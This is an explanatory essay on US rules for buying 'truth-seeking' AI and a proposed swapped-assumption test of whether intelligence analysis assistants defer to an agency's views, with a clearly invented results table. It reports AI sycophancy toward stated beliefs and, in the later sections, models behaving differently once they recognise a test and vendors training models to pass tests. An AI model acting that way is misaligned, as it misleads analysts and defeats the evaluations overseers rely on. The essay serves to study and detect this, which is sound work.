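The US government has rules for buying "truth-seeking" AI, but they were written mainly to address political bias. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual and analytical requests truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

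In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires new contracts to include terms on both principles. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

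These requirements do not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence activities. For those systems, OMB only encourages agencies to follow the requirements where practicable. An assistant that drafts threat assessments at the CIA is therefore almost certainly exempt.

Extending the rules to such systems might not change much. An answer slanted toward an agency's assumption is hardly objective, so it arguably breaks the truth-seeking principle. But the guidance doesn't prescribe a test for this, and the neutrality principle restricts only developers, so it doesn't stop an agency from writing its own beliefs into a system prompt.

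Two other measures apply to intelligence work. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered its AI office to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models. The department includes the NSA. The order does not define objectivity, and the passage that mentions it is about ideological "tuning" by developers.

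Congress has also passed a law telling the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set standards for testing models (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The standards must cover performance and trustworthiness, but the law names translation and recognising objects in images as uses, not analysis. It also states that the new testing provisions do not authorise intelligence officers to tell a vendor to make a model favour a viewpoint. ETO AGORA's summary overstates this clause by calling it a prohibition, since the clause withholds a power rather than banning its use.

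According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the pending Senate bill would require the intelligence agencies' research arm to study how the agencies' use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation. A model's deference to alarmist assumptions would be a suitable topic for that study.

### A test with swapped assumptions

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff at a US Air Force wing ask how anyone could verify that a model meets the standards in ICD 203. A fairly simple experiment would do much to show whether a model defers to the agency.

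The testers would choose past cases whose outcomes they know and assemble the reports that analysts had at the time. They would then run the assistant with its normal system prompt and tools, changing only one sentence. It would say that the agency considers an attack likely in one version and unlikely in another, and the testers would leave it out of a third. The file would also state that the agency has no information beyond these reports, so the agency's view adds almost no evidence and should hardly change the assistant's answer.

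Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the testers might run each version 20 times. The table gives average probabilities of an attack for two files. All the numbers are invented.

| Agency's stated assumption | File A (an attack followed) | File B (no attack followed) | Average error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 0.125 |
| Attack likely | 75% | 60% | 0.211 |
| Attack unlikely | 40% | 15% | 0.191 |

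The error score, known as the Brier score, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it did not. With no stated assumption, file A scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 and file B scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.125.

The main result is that reversing the agency's assumption shifts the average answer by 35 points for file A and 45 for file B. If single answers typically vary by about 10 points, the difference between two averages of 20 runs has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could not plausibly explain either shift. In ICD 203's terms, the assistant would call the attack in file A "likely" or "unlikely" depending on one sentence about the agency's opinion.

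The test needs both real threats and false alarms. The assumption of a likely attack improved the score in file A from 0.16 to about 0.06, but worsened it in file B from 0.09 to 0.36. An agency that tested only on attacks it had once missed would see only the improvement and conclude that an alarmist prompt makes its assistant more accurate.

Comparing two versions of a question that make opposite assumptions is safer than comparing either with a version that makes none. Parikh found that rewording a neutral question could make the same models look resistant to pressure or roughly balanced. Using the simple difference in points also avoids the flaw in the hospital study's compliance formula, which exaggerates shifts in small estimates.

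The testers should also check that the assistant still responds to evidence. Suppose they add a report to file A that is four times as probable if an attack is coming as if one is not. With no stated assumption, the assistant's estimate should rise from 60 per cent to about 86. If a new anti-sycophancy instruction cuts the shift between assumptions to 5 points, but the estimate now rises only to 65 per cent, the assistant defers less to assumptions but also underreacts to evidence.

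Two files are far too few for a real test, because repeated runs reduce random variation but don't show whether the result holds for other cases. Testing 30 files, with three versions of each file and 20 runs of each version, would take 1,800 runs. This would cost about $3,000 at the $1.68 a run that Miao and colleagues paid for their statistical agents. The staff time to prepare the files would cost much more.

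### Known cases, recognised tests and changing models

Famous cases would make poor test files because the model may have learned their outcomes in training. Given a file on the aluminium tubes that Iraq sought before the 2003 war, it might put the chance of an Iraqi nuclear programme at 5 per cent whatever the agency's stated assumption, because its training data included the later finding that there was none. It would then appear accurate and free of sycophancy. Changing the names may not help if details such as the 81-millimetre rockets still identify the case. The testers can ask a separate copy of the model to identify each case and its outcome, and drop any file that it recognises. Old cases that are still secret and events after the model's training ended are better sources.

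Invented cases prevent models from relying on their memory of real events and let testers set the right answer in advance, as Allen and Peterson did with their hospitals. But these cases may look artificial, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Chupilkin's models became much less willing to start a war after reading one sentence that said they were in an alignment test. An assistant that recognised a test might likewise set aside the agency's assumption, but still follow it in ordinary use.

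One way around this is to replay real requests. After an analyst has finished with a question, software could send the same request and reports again with the opposite assumption, keeping the results out of the agency's working files. The model would have little to distinguish the replay from ordinary work. Testers could measure how much the answer shifted before anyone knew whether the threat was real, though they would have to wait for the outcome to score accuracy.

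A test is also less useful if its wording never changes. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when Parikh's users ended with "right?", but 48 points more often when they said they had already settled on a choice. A test that used only the "right?" version would have found no sycophancy. Agencies should therefore vary how they state the assumption and keep their files away from vendors, who might otherwise train models to pass the test.

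Finally, the assistant may change after it passes the test. The Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it wrote in its January order that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An agency may also edit the system prompt or add to the archive without changing the model. Each change could alter the shift, so a result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and archive that the agency tested. If staff had the files ready, they could probably repeat the test within a few days, but a 30-day deadline would leave them little time to fix any problems they found.
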